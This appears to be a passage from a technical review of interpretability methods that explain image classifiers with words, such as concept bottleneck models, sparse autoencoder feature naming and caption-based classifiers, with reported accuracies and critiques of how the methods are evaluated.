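After training, any word can serve as a concept, and its score is its similarity to the mapped image. In most bottleneck models, a further round of training finds the weight that connects each concept to each class. U-F²-CBM instead uses the similarity between the concept's text and the class name's text. Let $\tilde f$ be the mapped image, and let the rows of $C$ and $U$ be the vectors of the concepts and class names. The class scores are

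$$(\tilde f\,C^{\top})(C\,U^{\top})=\tilde f\,(C^{\top}C)\,U^{\top}$$

Sammani and colleagues tested the method on about 40 ImageNet classifiers. Mapping the features into the text space lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and the bottleneck lowered it by a little more.

| Classifier | Original | After mapping to text | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.8% | 73.9% |
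| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 84.2% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| BeiT-L/16 | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.5% | 87.3% | 86.4% |

They report that their models outperform all the CLIP-based bottlenecks in their comparison, but this is mostly because some of the underlying classifiers are better. With similar architectures, the results are close. The ResNet-50 bottleneck reaches 73.9%, compared with 72.9% for the best one built on CLIP's ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16, the CLIP-based model is slightly ahead, at 79.5%.

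As with any bottleneck model that has enough concepts, high accuracy is weak evidence that the words are meaningful. In the formula, the concept list appears only in the matrix $C^{\top}C$. If this matrix is a multiple of the identity, the concepts have no effect on the ranking of the classes, as Sammani and colleagues partly note. Their usual list has 20,000 words in a 384-dimensional space. The same number of random vectors would give a matrix close to a multiple of the identity, so meaningless concepts could give about the same accuracy.

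### General word lists and lists written for the classes

The 20,000 words are the most common in English, and Sammani and colleagues warn that this vocabulary introduces false associations through words with several meanings. A drake is a male duck, but the concepts for ImageNet's "drake" class included "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician Drake. The concepts for "African grey", a parrot, included "Tanzania" and "purple".

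They point out that "duck" still ranked highly for the drake and that the false associations make up only about 0.01% of the class's score. That percentage isn't reassuring, because if 20,000 words contributed equally, each would account for 0.005%, so a few correct words could contribute just as little.

The problem is considerably less severe with a list tailored to ImageNet, which Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) created for *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked the language model GPT-3 three things about each class: which features matter most for recognising it, what people commonly see around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the answers included "a wet suit" and "flippers". Five filters then remove concepts that

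- are longer than 30 characters,
- are too similar to a class name,
- are too similar to another concept,
- get low CLIP scores on all the training pictures, or
- prove too hard to learn from the classifier's features.

This left 4,505 concepts for ImageNet. For each one, the method learns a weighted sum of the classifier's features that follows CLIP's scores for the concept across the training pictures. With $q$ for the list of sums and $p$ for the list of CLIP scores, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it maximises

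$$\frac{q^3\cdot p^3}{\|q^3\|\,\|p^3\|}$$

Cubing each number gives more influence to the pictures that fit the concept best. A final layer then predicts the class from 25 to 35 concepts. On ImageNet, the model was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original ResNet-50.

When Oikarinen and colleagues let all the concepts contribute, accuracy rose to 74.1%, but in their example the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the decision. U-F²-CBM has the same problem with a much longer list of concepts.

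Language models can cover specialised classes that other sources of words miss. ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, contains nothing about birds such as the groove-billed ani, and a bottleneck with its concepts was 2.2% accurate on CUB, compared with 74.3% for one with concepts from GPT-3. But a list generated from class names contains what people typically write about those classes. The classifier in the MILAN experiment relied on text in the corner of the picture, and nothing in the class names would have led a language model to list that. A general list would probably contain "text" or "letter". The question about surroundings can add common backgrounds to the list, but not the quirks of a particular dataset.

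Some omissions have other causes. Oikarinen and colleagues say that GPT-3 sometimes fails to produce an important concept and that the fine patterns that separate two species of snake are hard to put into words. They suggest having an expert check the list of concepts. Their filters can also remove useful concepts. CIFAR-10 includes horses, deer and dogs, but the filters dropped "legs" and "long legs" because CLIP's scores for them were too low. The small size of the pictures probably caused the low scores.

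GPT-3's list of concepts also changes from one run to the next. A second list for ImageNet gave almost the same accuracy, 71.9%, but the concepts and weights in the explanations could differ considerably, as they do when the probe dataset changes.

Sammani and colleagues compared the two kinds of list in their own models and found that the general list was more accurate for all four classifiers they tested, by 2.3 to 2.9 points. They attribute this to spurious and invented associations in the language model's lists. This explanation fits poorly with the drake example, where the general list had the false associations. A longer and more varied list may simply preserve more of the classifier's information, whatever its words mean. For an explanation, it may be better to combine the two lists and then check the words against pictures, because concepts chosen in advance may be impossible to learn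 from the data, as De Santis and colleagues point out.

### Translating only the features that decide

Mapping all of a classifier's features into CLIP's space produces a description of everything in the image, including things that played no part in the prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives the example of a cat on some cushions. Text-To-Concept, an earlier method that maps features this way, explains the prediction "cat" with "cushions", while the paper's own method, TEXTER, gives "whisker spots".

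TEXTER first estimates how much each neuron contributed to the predicted class. For a neuron that feeds directly into a linear final layer, this is its activation multiplied by its weight for the class. TEXTER then takes the six neurons that contributed most and generates a synthetic picture, called a concept image, that activates them strongly. The classifier processes this picture, a linear map carries the resulting features into CLIP's space, and CLIP finds the closest candidate phrases. Each class has 130 candidates. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the class name, and an image-text model writes the other 30 after seeing the photograph.

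Yamauchi and colleagues checked the concept images by running them through the classifier. A ResNet-50 gave them the same class as the original photograph 92% of the time. A vision transformer did so only 11% of the time, but this rose to 99% when TEXTER used the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the network's own neurons. The six selected features are therefore usually enough to produce the prediction, though this test doesn't measure whether the phrases describe them correctly.

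The main test of the phrases is circular because it measures how well they match the concept images, which TEXTER, but not Text-To-Concept, uses to choose its phrases. When the comparison used the original photographs instead, Text-To-Concept scored higher.

In their supplement, Yamauchi and colleagues report a better test, which runs the classifier on altered photographs. A segmentation model found the regions that matched each phrase, and the researchers added these regions step by step to a blank image while measuring the class's score. TEXTER's phrases averaged between 0.41 and 0.55 across five classifiers, but random phrases from the same candidates scored only 0.01 to 0.04 lower. Text-To-Concept did worse than random for two of the classifiers. TEXTER therefore has a real but small advantage. The test can't assess phrases that no single region shows, such as "pair bonding behavior",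 which TEXTER gave for a picture of bee-eaters.

The candidate list also limits what TEXTER can find. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER's explanation was "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the classifier had mistaken twigs for an insect's limbs, which is plausible. But many of the candidates were phrases a language model had written about stick insects, and "twigs" might not have been among them.

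### Whether the words describe the classifier or the map

Even a well-trained map can introduce concepts that the classifier doesn't use. Of all possible maps, the one with the smallest squared error sends a set of features to the average CLIP embedding of the training pictures that produce those features:

$$P^*(z)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u(x)\mid f(x)=z\,]$$

A classifier might recognise fire engines only by their red colour. Suppose ten training pictures produce identical features, and eight of them show ladders. The map sends all ten to the same point, close to pictures with ladders, so a red car with no ladder gets a high score for "ladder". The return map, $Q$, causes a similar error. If CounTEX adds "ladder" to a picture of a white van, $Q$ produces the features of red vehicles, because those usually go with ladders, and the prediction becomes "fire engine". The explanation would present ladders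 as important, although adding a real ladder to the photograph would not change the prediction.

Kim and colleagues found that, for the two ResNets, their maps had an error of 21% to 25% of the embedding's size when mapping into CLIP's space and 23% to 33% when mapping back. They compare this with the distance between two pictures of the same class, which is 68% to 77%. The maps therefore preserve more than the class, but an explanation may depend on much smaller differences. A low error also wouldn't rule out the ladder problem, because features that usually occur together are easy to predict from one another.

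Editing the photograph and running the classifier again tests an explanation directly. Kim and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a hippopotamus that a classifier had labelled "rhinoceros". CounTEX's explanation was to add "water" and remove "field", so they used an image editor to replace the background with water, and the prediction changed to "hippopotamus". The explanation also fits the training pictures, where most of the rhinoceroses stand in fields and many of the hippopotamuses are in water. This test is the best evidence in the paper, but it covers only one photograph, and the classifier was a linear layer on CLIP, which needs no map. The same test on a ResNet would have addressed the objection.

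U-F²-CBM does without CLIP but still depends on a text encoder, so the problem remains. Its map is trained to place a picture of a tench near the word "tench", but not to preserve anything else the classifier has detected, such as water. A high score for "freshwater" may therefore come from the encoder's association of that word with "tench". For "dumbbell", the top concept was a phrase about lifting an arm. Sammani and colleagues link this to the known bias that most training pictures of dumbbells include an arm, but texts about dumbbells also mention lifting and arms. In a comparison of two sharks, Sammani and colleagues say that "lobster hammer" reflects the hammerhead's distinctive head. It could just as well come from the word "hammer" in the class's name, since they had turned off the filter that removes such matches.

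*Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (2025) does the opposite and maps text into the classifier's own space. Its method learns this mapping from pairs, each consisting of a class name and the vector that represents that class in the classifier. This leaves the image features unchanged, but an ImageNet classifier provides only 1,000 pairs, so the positions of all other words are guesses based on those pairs.

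Sammani and colleagues tested their map by giving it the features of a different picture. Accuracy fell below 2%, so the map does use the features. On ten ImageNet classes, setting the scores of five relevant concepts per class to zero lowered accuracy by about 20 points. This shows that the concepts matter to the bottleneck, but the original classifier has no such scores to remove. They also found that their models and CLIP pick similar concepts for the same pictures, and count this as evidence that the concepts are right. The agreement could equally mean that both reflect common associations between words, whatever the particular classifier has learned.

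*Measuring what truly drives an image classifier's decision* (2026), a newer paper by TEXTER's developers, returns to the classifier's own scores. Its test measures how quickly the score for a class changes when the features move in a direction derived from a text, much as TCAV does with directions derived from pictures. A phrase that has no effect on the score would fail this test even if it described the photograph perfectly. But "ladder" could still pass for the red-only classifier if its direction also makes the features redder.

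## Finding features first and naming them afterwards

Label-free bottleneck models and TEXTER start from a list of concepts and look for each one in the network. The network may not have learned some of them, and the explanation omits anything the network has learned that isn't on the list. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) reverse the order in *Discover-then-Name*. They train a sparse autoencoder to find recurring features in CLIP's image embeddings, choose a word for each feature, and then train a classifier on the named features.

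### The three steps

The autoencoder rewrites an image's CLIP embedding $u$ as a sum of learned vectors. In the main experiments, it turns the 1,024 numbers in the embedding into 8,192 feature values, $z=\max(0,W_E^{\top}u)$, most of which are zero for any one image. Each feature $c$ has its own vector $p_c$, and the rebuilt embedding is $\hat u=\sum_c z_c\,p_c$. Training adjusts $W_E$ and the vectors to minimise

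$$\|\hat u-u\|^2+\lambda\sum_c z_c$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each embedding from a few of them. SpLiCE also describes an image as a sum of vectors with non-negative weights, but its vectors are embeddings of words from a list, while the autoencoder learns its vectors during training. The training uses images from Conceptual Captions without their captions.

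The second step gives each feature the word whose text embedding points most nearly the same way as its vector:

$$\text{name}(c)=\arg\max_{v\in V}\ \cos\bigl(p_c,\,T(v)\bigr)$$

Here $T$ is CLIP's text network and $V$ is the list of 20,000 common English words that CLIP-Dissect uses. The naming step needs no probe images, because $p_c$ already lies in CLIP's space. It doesn't work for an ordinary ResNet, whose features don't lie in that space.

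The third step trains a linear classifier on the feature values, with a penalty that favours small weights. Rao and colleagues used the same features and names for four datasets. The table shows the results for CLIP's ViT-B/16 network, with the label-free models of Oikarinen and colleagues for comparison.

| Dataset | Linear classifier on CLIP embeddings | Discover-then-Name | Label-free, concepts from GPT-3 |
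|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.2% | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| Places365 | 55.1% | 55.1% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 82.1% | 77.4% |

With CLIP's ResNet-50, Discover-then-Name reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for the embeddings themselves. The researchers chose the autoencoder's settings by its performance on ImageNet, so the features are not entirely independent of the task. However, choosing the settings separately for each dataset changed accuracy by less than two points.

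These figures show that the features preserve most of what CLIP's embeddings contain. They can't be used to judge whether the names are accurate, because the classifier uses only the feature values, so shuffling all the names would leave every figure in the table unchanged. High accuracy also requires many features. When De Santis and colleagues limited the ViT-B/16 version to an average of five concepts per decision, its ImageNet accuracy was 60.2%.

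### Whether the names fit

Rao and colleagues tested the names in an internal survey of 22 people. For each of 15 features, respondents saw the 12 images that activated it most, drawn from three datasets. They rated whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. The features were rated higher than nine of CLIP's own neurons with names from CLIP-Dissect. Ratings fell as the cosine between a feature's vector and its name fell, and some features in the lowest group had no recognisable meaning. Like the ratings of CLIP-Dissect's names, these ratings cover only the most activating images.

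A second test used SUN Attributes, a set of photographs that people have labelled with 102 attributes. The researchers named the features from this list, then compared the names of the features active on each photograph with its human labels. The intersection over union of the two sets averaged 18.3%. Scoring the attribute words directly against the photographs with CLIP gave 22.0%, so on this test the learned features agreed slightly less with the human labels.

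The strongest evidence for the names comes from using them to change the classifier. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to separate landbirds from waterbirds on photographs in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water. They then kept five features per class. The landbird features were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and the waterbird features were named "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Keeping only the five features named after birds raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 57.5% to 71.3%, and on landbirds over water from 71.3% to 86.6%. Keeping only the other five lowered both to under 29%. The names were good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, though "clic" is meaningless to a reader.

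### What the images and the word list decide

The training images determine which features the autoencoder can learn. If a feature is active on a share $q$ of the images and lowers the loss by $g$ on each of them, it lowers the average loss by $qg$. A detail that matters in one image out of 100,000 therefore has almost no influence on training. Rao and colleagues found no features for fine details such as the parts of a bird, and attribute this to the size and nature of Conceptual Captions. The comparison of ADE20K and Pascal showed the same base-rate problem, but here a rare concept fails to become a feature at all.

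The word list determines what a reader can learn about the features. Rao and colleagues used three versions of the list to name two features that respond to different kinds of bridge.

| Word list | Feature for arch bridges | Feature for suspension bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Common words plus "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" | arch bridge | suspension bridge |
| Common words | bridges | bridges |
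| Common words without the bridge name | prague | lisbon |

Prague has a famous arch bridge and Lisbon a famous suspension bridge, so the cities' names are close to the features' vectors. Suppose the second feature has a value of 2 for some photograph and a weight of 1.5 for the class "suspension bridge". It adds 3 to the score whichever list the researchers use, so the prediction stays the same. But with the third list, the explanation is "lisbon: +3", and a reader might conclude that the classifier recognises a city. Testing the classifier on photographs of Lisbon without the bridge would expose the mistake.

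A bad name in Discover-then-Name does not affect the feature, so researchers can correct it later without retraining anything, whereas a word missing from the vocabulary in SpLiCE changes the weights. Researchers first have to notice that a name is wrong, which can be hard when it is an ordinary word like "lisbon".

Learning more features doesn't ensure that they match the concepts a user wants. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses CLIP-Dissect to name the 65,536 features of a CLIP autoencoder. The names covered 96.3% of Broden's concepts, but this is a weak test because there were more than 50 features per concept and CLIP-Dissect always returns a name. Coverage was lower for broader lists of concepts. About a fifth of the features were easy to interpret, but changing their values had little effect on the output of a model that describes images.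 The proposed remedy adds a second set of features trained on concepts the user specifies, so it requires a predefined list again.

### Training CLIP with sparse features

An autoencoder approximates a finished network and loses some information. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a new CLIP whose embeddings are sparse from the start. They made two changes to the usual training, widening the embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296 and setting negative values to zero. They trained the model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. In its sparser version, only about 0.5% of the numbers are active for a typical image.

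That version classified 77.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly without labelled examples, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data. Both averaged 75.1% over six such tests. Given a caption, that version ranked the matching COCO photograph first 41.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues suspect that their version concentrates on the main subject, while captions mention several things. If so, explanations built from its features would tend to leave out the background.

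Because text and images share the same features, the researchers could name a feature simply by running 98,619 words through the text network and noting which ones activated it most. The list combines the 20,000 common words with one word from each group of synonyms in WordNet, a large dictionary database. They report that the top words and top images have related meanings for most features. But a feature they call "British" responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly names of cities. This is the same kind of error as "lisbon", even though the list is almost five times as long as Rao and colleagues'.

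Images that activate the same feature resemble each other slightly more than images that share a feature in earlier autoencoders. The average cosine similarity on ImageNet was 0.56, compared with 0.52 for two existing CLIP autoencoders and 0.49 for the dataset as a whole. This measure of consistency doesn't involve the features' names.

Qin and colleagues tested the names more directly by connecting the sparse model to a language model that answers questions about pictures. They switched off the features that the correct class name activated most and turned up those for another class. Across 50,000 ImageNet pictures, the answers moved away from the correct name and towards the other one, although strong changes to many features produced garbled answers. The features that a name activates therefore influence the system's answers about an image, at least for the names of common objects.

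A feature's name also applies to only one version of the model. During training, one feature's name changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" and then to "David Beckham". Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't carry over directly to existing CLIP models, so Sparse CLIP explains only classifiers built on it.

### Features from the classifier being explained

M-CBM, by De Santis and colleagues, trains its autoencoder on the classifier's activations for the classifier's own training images, so it needs neither CLIP nor an outside image collection. To name a feature, M-CBM gives GPT-4.1 ten images that activate the feature and ten that don't, with the relevant regions highlighted in the first ten. Half of the non-activating images closely resemble the activating ones and serve the same purpose as FALCON's contrast images. GPT-4.1 may answer with any phrase except a class name.

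The researchers regard the resulting name as "only a hypothesis" and don't use the feature itself in the explanation. GPT-4.1 marks whether each of about 1,000 images contains the named concept. Half of these images activate the feature. A new layer learns to predict these marks from the classifier's activations, and a final layer predicts the class from the resulting concept scores. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the ImageNet model.

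This brings the score closer to its name but may take it further from the original feature. Suppose a feature responds to reeds behind a bird and GPT-4.1 names it "striped belly". The new layer will learn to detect striped bellies as well as it can. The explanation is then consistent, but striped bellies may have had nothing to do with the original classifier's decision. De Santis and colleagues saw a mild case of this with skin lesions, where some concepts referred to skin tone. They think GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting around the lesion.

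With an average of five concepts per decision, M-CBM stays much closer to the original classifier than Discover-then-Name does.

| Dataset | Original classifier | M-CBM | Discover-then-Name, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 48.1% |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 79.4% | 72.8% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 60.2% |

Part of M-CBM's advantage comes from starting with networks already trained on these datasets, whereas Discover-then-Name starts with a general CLIP. To test how much the concepts' meanings contribute to accuracy, De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random words. The real concepts gave higher accuracy when explanations had three to five concepts, but the difference nearly vanished with ten or more. Only the short explanations therefore give evidence that the meanings matter. The researchers add that there is still no systematic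 way to check whether a bottleneck model has learned the intended concept or something that merely occurs with it.

### Changing one thing in the picture

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested for this confusion in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of CUB and COCO images. For each concept that people had labelled, they found the feature, or group of up to three features, whose activity best fitted the labels. A group counts as active when any of its features is active. They measured the fit with the F1 score, which is 1 if the features are active on exactly the labelled images.

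They then made pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image generator edited photographs of birds, for example by adding spots to a solid-coloured breast, and removed one kind of object from COCO scenes. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs remained. Some of the bird pairs still contain errors, since a blind recheck rejected about 11% of the pairs that the classifier had passed.

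For each pair, the features matched to a concept can switch on (+1), switch off (−1) or stay as they were (0). If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change for the concept that the edit adds and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average for the one it removes, the score is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If the "spotted" features switch on and the "solid" features switch off, the pair scores $1-(-1)=2$. If neither reacts, it scores 0, even if the features matched the labels well on ordinary photographs. For COCO, where the edits only remove things, the maximum score is 1.

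Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero, as they should, whereas a common measure of whether a feature's images resemble each other barely distinguished them from trained ones. Fitting the labels also differed from responding to the concept. In one type of autoencoder trained on CLIP embeddings of birds, the fit improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, even after subtracting the fit an untrained one achieves by chance, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but their bird autoencoders learned from only about 6,000 photographs, so the advice may not apply to autoencoders trained on millions.

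The edits also switched some features on or off that should have stayed the same. This happened to features matched to unchanged concepts in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider this low. Some of the switching may come from imperfect edits, but 21% is high for a method meant to isolate single attributes.

One feature in a COCO autoencoder was the best match for "sports ball". The four images that activated it most all show tennis, and one has no visible ball. Removing the ball from a tennis photograph would probably leave the feature active, since the court and players would still be there. The autoencoder found a concept that a method restricted to COCO's labels could not have proposed, because COCO has no label for tennis scenes. But the feature's name still came from those labels, and a reader who sees only "sports ball" gets a plausible but wrong account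 of what the network responds to.

### Predicting a feature from its description

If a description is right, it should be possible to predict from it where a feature will be active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a score for image features, adapting a method from research on language models. They divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid, and the model LLaVA writes a caption for every patch. The language model Gemma then does two tasks:

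1. It reads the captions for five images that strongly activate a feature, together with the activation in each patch on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a one-sentence description.
2. It reads the captions for five other strongly activating images and five random ones, and uses the description to predict the activation in each of the 160 patches.

The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The researchers tested 27 combinations of three image networks, three datasets and three kinds of autoencoder, with up to 200 features in each. The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the embeddings, but the average prediction scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions among the patches in one combination, and the score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry relevant information.

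A description can predict a feature's activations well and still be wrong. Gemma described one feature as responding to green vegetation, and Gemma's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual activations. But among the patches it was given, one showing blue sky with clouds had an activation of 6, the same as a green leaf and higher than a patch of grass, which had 5. Patches with a bird's feathers had 3. The feature may respond to the background behind a bird, which is often green. If so, "green vegetation" would predict most of the activations correctly but mislead someone who wanted to know how the feature responds when the bird is in the air.

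Chiaburu and colleagues compared Gemma with 16 people on two features, "branches" and "water". The people did the same tasks as Gemma, but from the images themselves. Gemma scored 0.66 on "branches" and 0.88 on "water", while the people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores and the people's had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This supports the method only weakly, and both features have unusually clear meanings.

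The new prediction score also ranks features differently from existing scores. For DINOv2 on bird photographs, the autoencoder's features score 0.35 and the network's own neurons 0.28, but the neurons do slightly better on a measure of how similar a feature's images are. It is hard to choose between the features and the neurons on these numbers, partly because the prediction score depends on the captions. The researchers asked LLaVA only for textures, shapes and colours, and many of Gemma's descriptions are rather general. A low score may mean that a feature has no clear meaning, or that the captions left out what it responds to.

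## Explanations built from machine-written captions

Most image datasets have no captions, but a model that accepts images can now write them. Chiaburu and colleagues used such captions to test the features of autoencoders. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) presents CaBM, a classifier that classifies images using only their machine-written captions. Its concepts are phrases from those captions, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

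### A classifier that reads captions

CaBM works in four steps:

1. A language model learns what kind of images the dataset contains and proposes a checklist of attributes, such as colour, texture and the shape of parts. The checklist becomes a fixed prompt, which also discourages naming the class.
2. Qwen3-VL, a model that processes pictures and text, follows the prompt to write five captions per image (three for ImageNet). Each caption uses a different temperature, a setting that controls how much the wording varies.
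3. A program replaces any class name or broader group name with a neutral term such as "the object".
4. RoBERTa, a text network, learns to predict the class from a caption. For a new image, CaBM averages the class scores over all the captions and picks the highest.

In many bottleneck models, the concept scores carry extra information about the class that is unrelated to the concepts' names, a problem called leakage. Cagliyan and colleagues describe CaBM as free of leakage by construction, because RoBERTa never receives the image and its training can't change the captions. This rules out hidden signals from the pixels. But Qwen3-VL may recognise a species that the prompt discourages it from naming, and describe it in characteristic wording that would remain even if the name were deleted.

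### Erasing phrases

To find the phrases that matter, CaBM goes through the captions of correctly classified training images. The gradient of the class score suggests candidate phrases in each caption. CaBM then erases one candidate at a time and measures how far the score falls:

$$\Delta(p)=\max\bigl(0,\;z_y(c)-z_y(c\setminus p)\bigr)$$

Here $z_y(c)$ is the score for class $y$ given the caption $c$, and $c\setminus p$ is the caption without the phrase $p$. RoBERTa's training sometimes drops random words, so captions with gaps are not entirely unlike its training inputs.

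Take an invented caption for a photograph of a cardinal: "The object has a red crest, red wings, a black mask and a long tail, and sits on a snowy branch." Suppose its score for "cardinal" is 8.0.

| Erased phrase | Score without it | Importance $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| red crest | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| black mask | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| snowy branch | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| red wings | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| long tail | 8.3 | 0 |

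The "snowy branch" counts as evidence although it isn't part of the bird, so the method can reveal that a classifier uses the background, if the captions mention it. Repetition in a caption can make an important property look unimportant. Erasing "red wings" has little effect because "red crest" still gives the colour, but erasing both might lower the score by much more than 2.0, the sum of the separate drops.

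Within each class, CaBM next groups similar phrases, such as "red crest" and "pointed red crest", and ranks each group by the sum of its drops. This favours common phrases. A phrase with a drop of 0.2 in each of 400 captions totals 80 and outranks one with a drop of 1.9 in each of 40 captions, which totals 76. The top concept for a class may therefore be one that appears often in Qwen3-VL's captions rather than the most decisive feature.

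### Accuracy and the quality of the phrases

The table compares CaBM's accuracy with that of three bottleneck models that use image features. The label-free model and VLG-CBM take their concepts from a language model, and HybridCBM adds learned concepts to those from a language model.

| Dataset | CaBM | Label-free | VLG-CBM | HybridCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 87.3% | 89.6% | 97.9% |
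| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 68.8% | 68.3% | 86.2% |
| CUB (birds) | 76.9% | 58.6% | 68.0% | 84.3% |
| Food-101 | 93.7% | 77.7% | 81.6% | 92.6% |
| Flowers-102 | 84.2% | 94.4% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | 73.9% | 67.5% | 65.7% | 83.7% |

Captions evidently preserve enough information to recognise most objects. On flowers, however, CaBM is at least ten points behind every rival, perhaps because small differences between petals are hard to put into words. As Cagliyan and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is little evidence of which design is better, because the underlying networks differ. The label-free and VLG-CBM results come from convolutional networks. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, the label-free model used a vision transformer, and its ImageNet result was slightly better than CaBM's.

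Cagliyan and colleagues used three measures to judge the concepts for the CUB birds. The first is how close a class's concepts are to the class name in CLIP's text space, and the second is how far apart the concepts of different classes are. The third uses GPT-3.5 to label each phrase as associated with its class or not.

| Method | Similarity to class name | Distance between classes | Accepted by GPT-3.5 |
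|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.07 | 86% |
| HybridCBM | 0.40 | 0.80 | 46% |
| CaBM | 0.52 | 0.16 | 92% |

HybridCBM's distance is large partly because its training pushes concepts apart. None of the three measures involves a photograph, so facts copied from a bird guide could score well on all of them. A more useful test replaced VLG-CBM's original concept list with CaBM's concepts. With about five concepts per decision, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 76.3% on CUB and by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the two CIFAR datasets. CaBM's phrases are therefore at least as useful for classification as a language model's list, but hardly more so.

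The intervention test covered the 20 classes that CaBM most often got wrong in each of three datasets. The researchers added the top concept of the correct class to every caption and ran the same text classifier again. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on CUB, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.6% to 72.8% on Flowers-102.

The CaBM paper presents the effect of adding phrases to captions as evidence of faithfulness. The test does show that the classifier responds to the phrases, but CaBM had selected each phrase because removing it lowered the score for its class, so adding it should raise that score. The test also differs from correcting a wrong concept in an ordinary bottleneck model, because the phrase was added to every caption whether or not the picture showed it. The published results include no rival method and no control with phrases from other classes, so they can't show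 that CaBM is easier to correct than other bottleneck models.

### Captioning a classifier's mistakes

CaBM is a new classifier, and Cagliyan and colleagues say it can't explain an existing one. Someone could train the text network to reproduce another classifier's predictions, but this would show only which phrases accompany those predictions, as the regression behind the "bedroom" example does. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) probe an existing network by transplanting some of its activations into CLIP, but they use four captions written by hand.

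An earlier method applies machine-written captions to an existing classifier's errors. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, call it Bias-to-Text. It takes the images of one class that the classifier got wrong, captions them with a model called ClipCap, and extracts the common keywords. Some of these, such as "bird", describe the whole class and not the errors in particular. To filter them out, the method uses CLIP to compare each keyword $a$ with the misclassified images and the correctly classified ones:

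$$s(a)=\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}})$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and the images in a group. A high score means that the keyword fits the errors better.

One of the tested classifiers distinguished waterbirds from landbirds and had again been trained on pictures in which most waterbirds appeared over water. For the waterbirds it got wrong, the keyword "bamboo" scored 2.85, while "bird" scored −0.09. (The published scores must be scaled up, probably by 100, since two cosines can't differ by more than 2.) The keyword describes the pictures the classifier gets wrong, not a feature it uses to recognize waterbirds. It learned to rely on water in the background, and fails when a waterbird stands in front of bamboo instead.

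Kim and colleagues also ranked the waterbird pictures by how well they fit "bamboo" and calculated a "subgroup accuracy" of 0.29, meaning that a correctly classified picture fits "bamboo" better than a misclassified one only 29% of the time. A value of 0.5 would mean no relation to the errors. Across keywords, this measure had a correlation of −0.95 with the score $s$. They take this as confirmation that the score reflects how serious a bias is. But both are calculated by comparing the same CLIP similarities for the same two groups of pictures, so they would agree closely even if CLIP were wrong about which pictures show bamboo.

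Retraining gives better evidence that the keywords identified a real weakness. Kim and colleagues used CLIP and the keywords to sort the training pictures into groups by background, then trained a classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, about the same as with human labels for the background (89.9%), while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.1%. "Bamboo" no longer appeared among the keywords for the remaining errors, but the score for "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97, so retraining didn't remove the weakness completely.

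When the method was applied to CLIP itself as an ImageNet classifier, the keyword "flower" turned up for pictures of ants that CLIP had misclassified as bees. The keyword "bee" turned up for pictures labelled "fly" in the dataset, but those pictures did show bees, so the labels were wrong. Researchers can use the keywords to decide where to look for errors, but they still have to check whether the classifier or the label is wrong.

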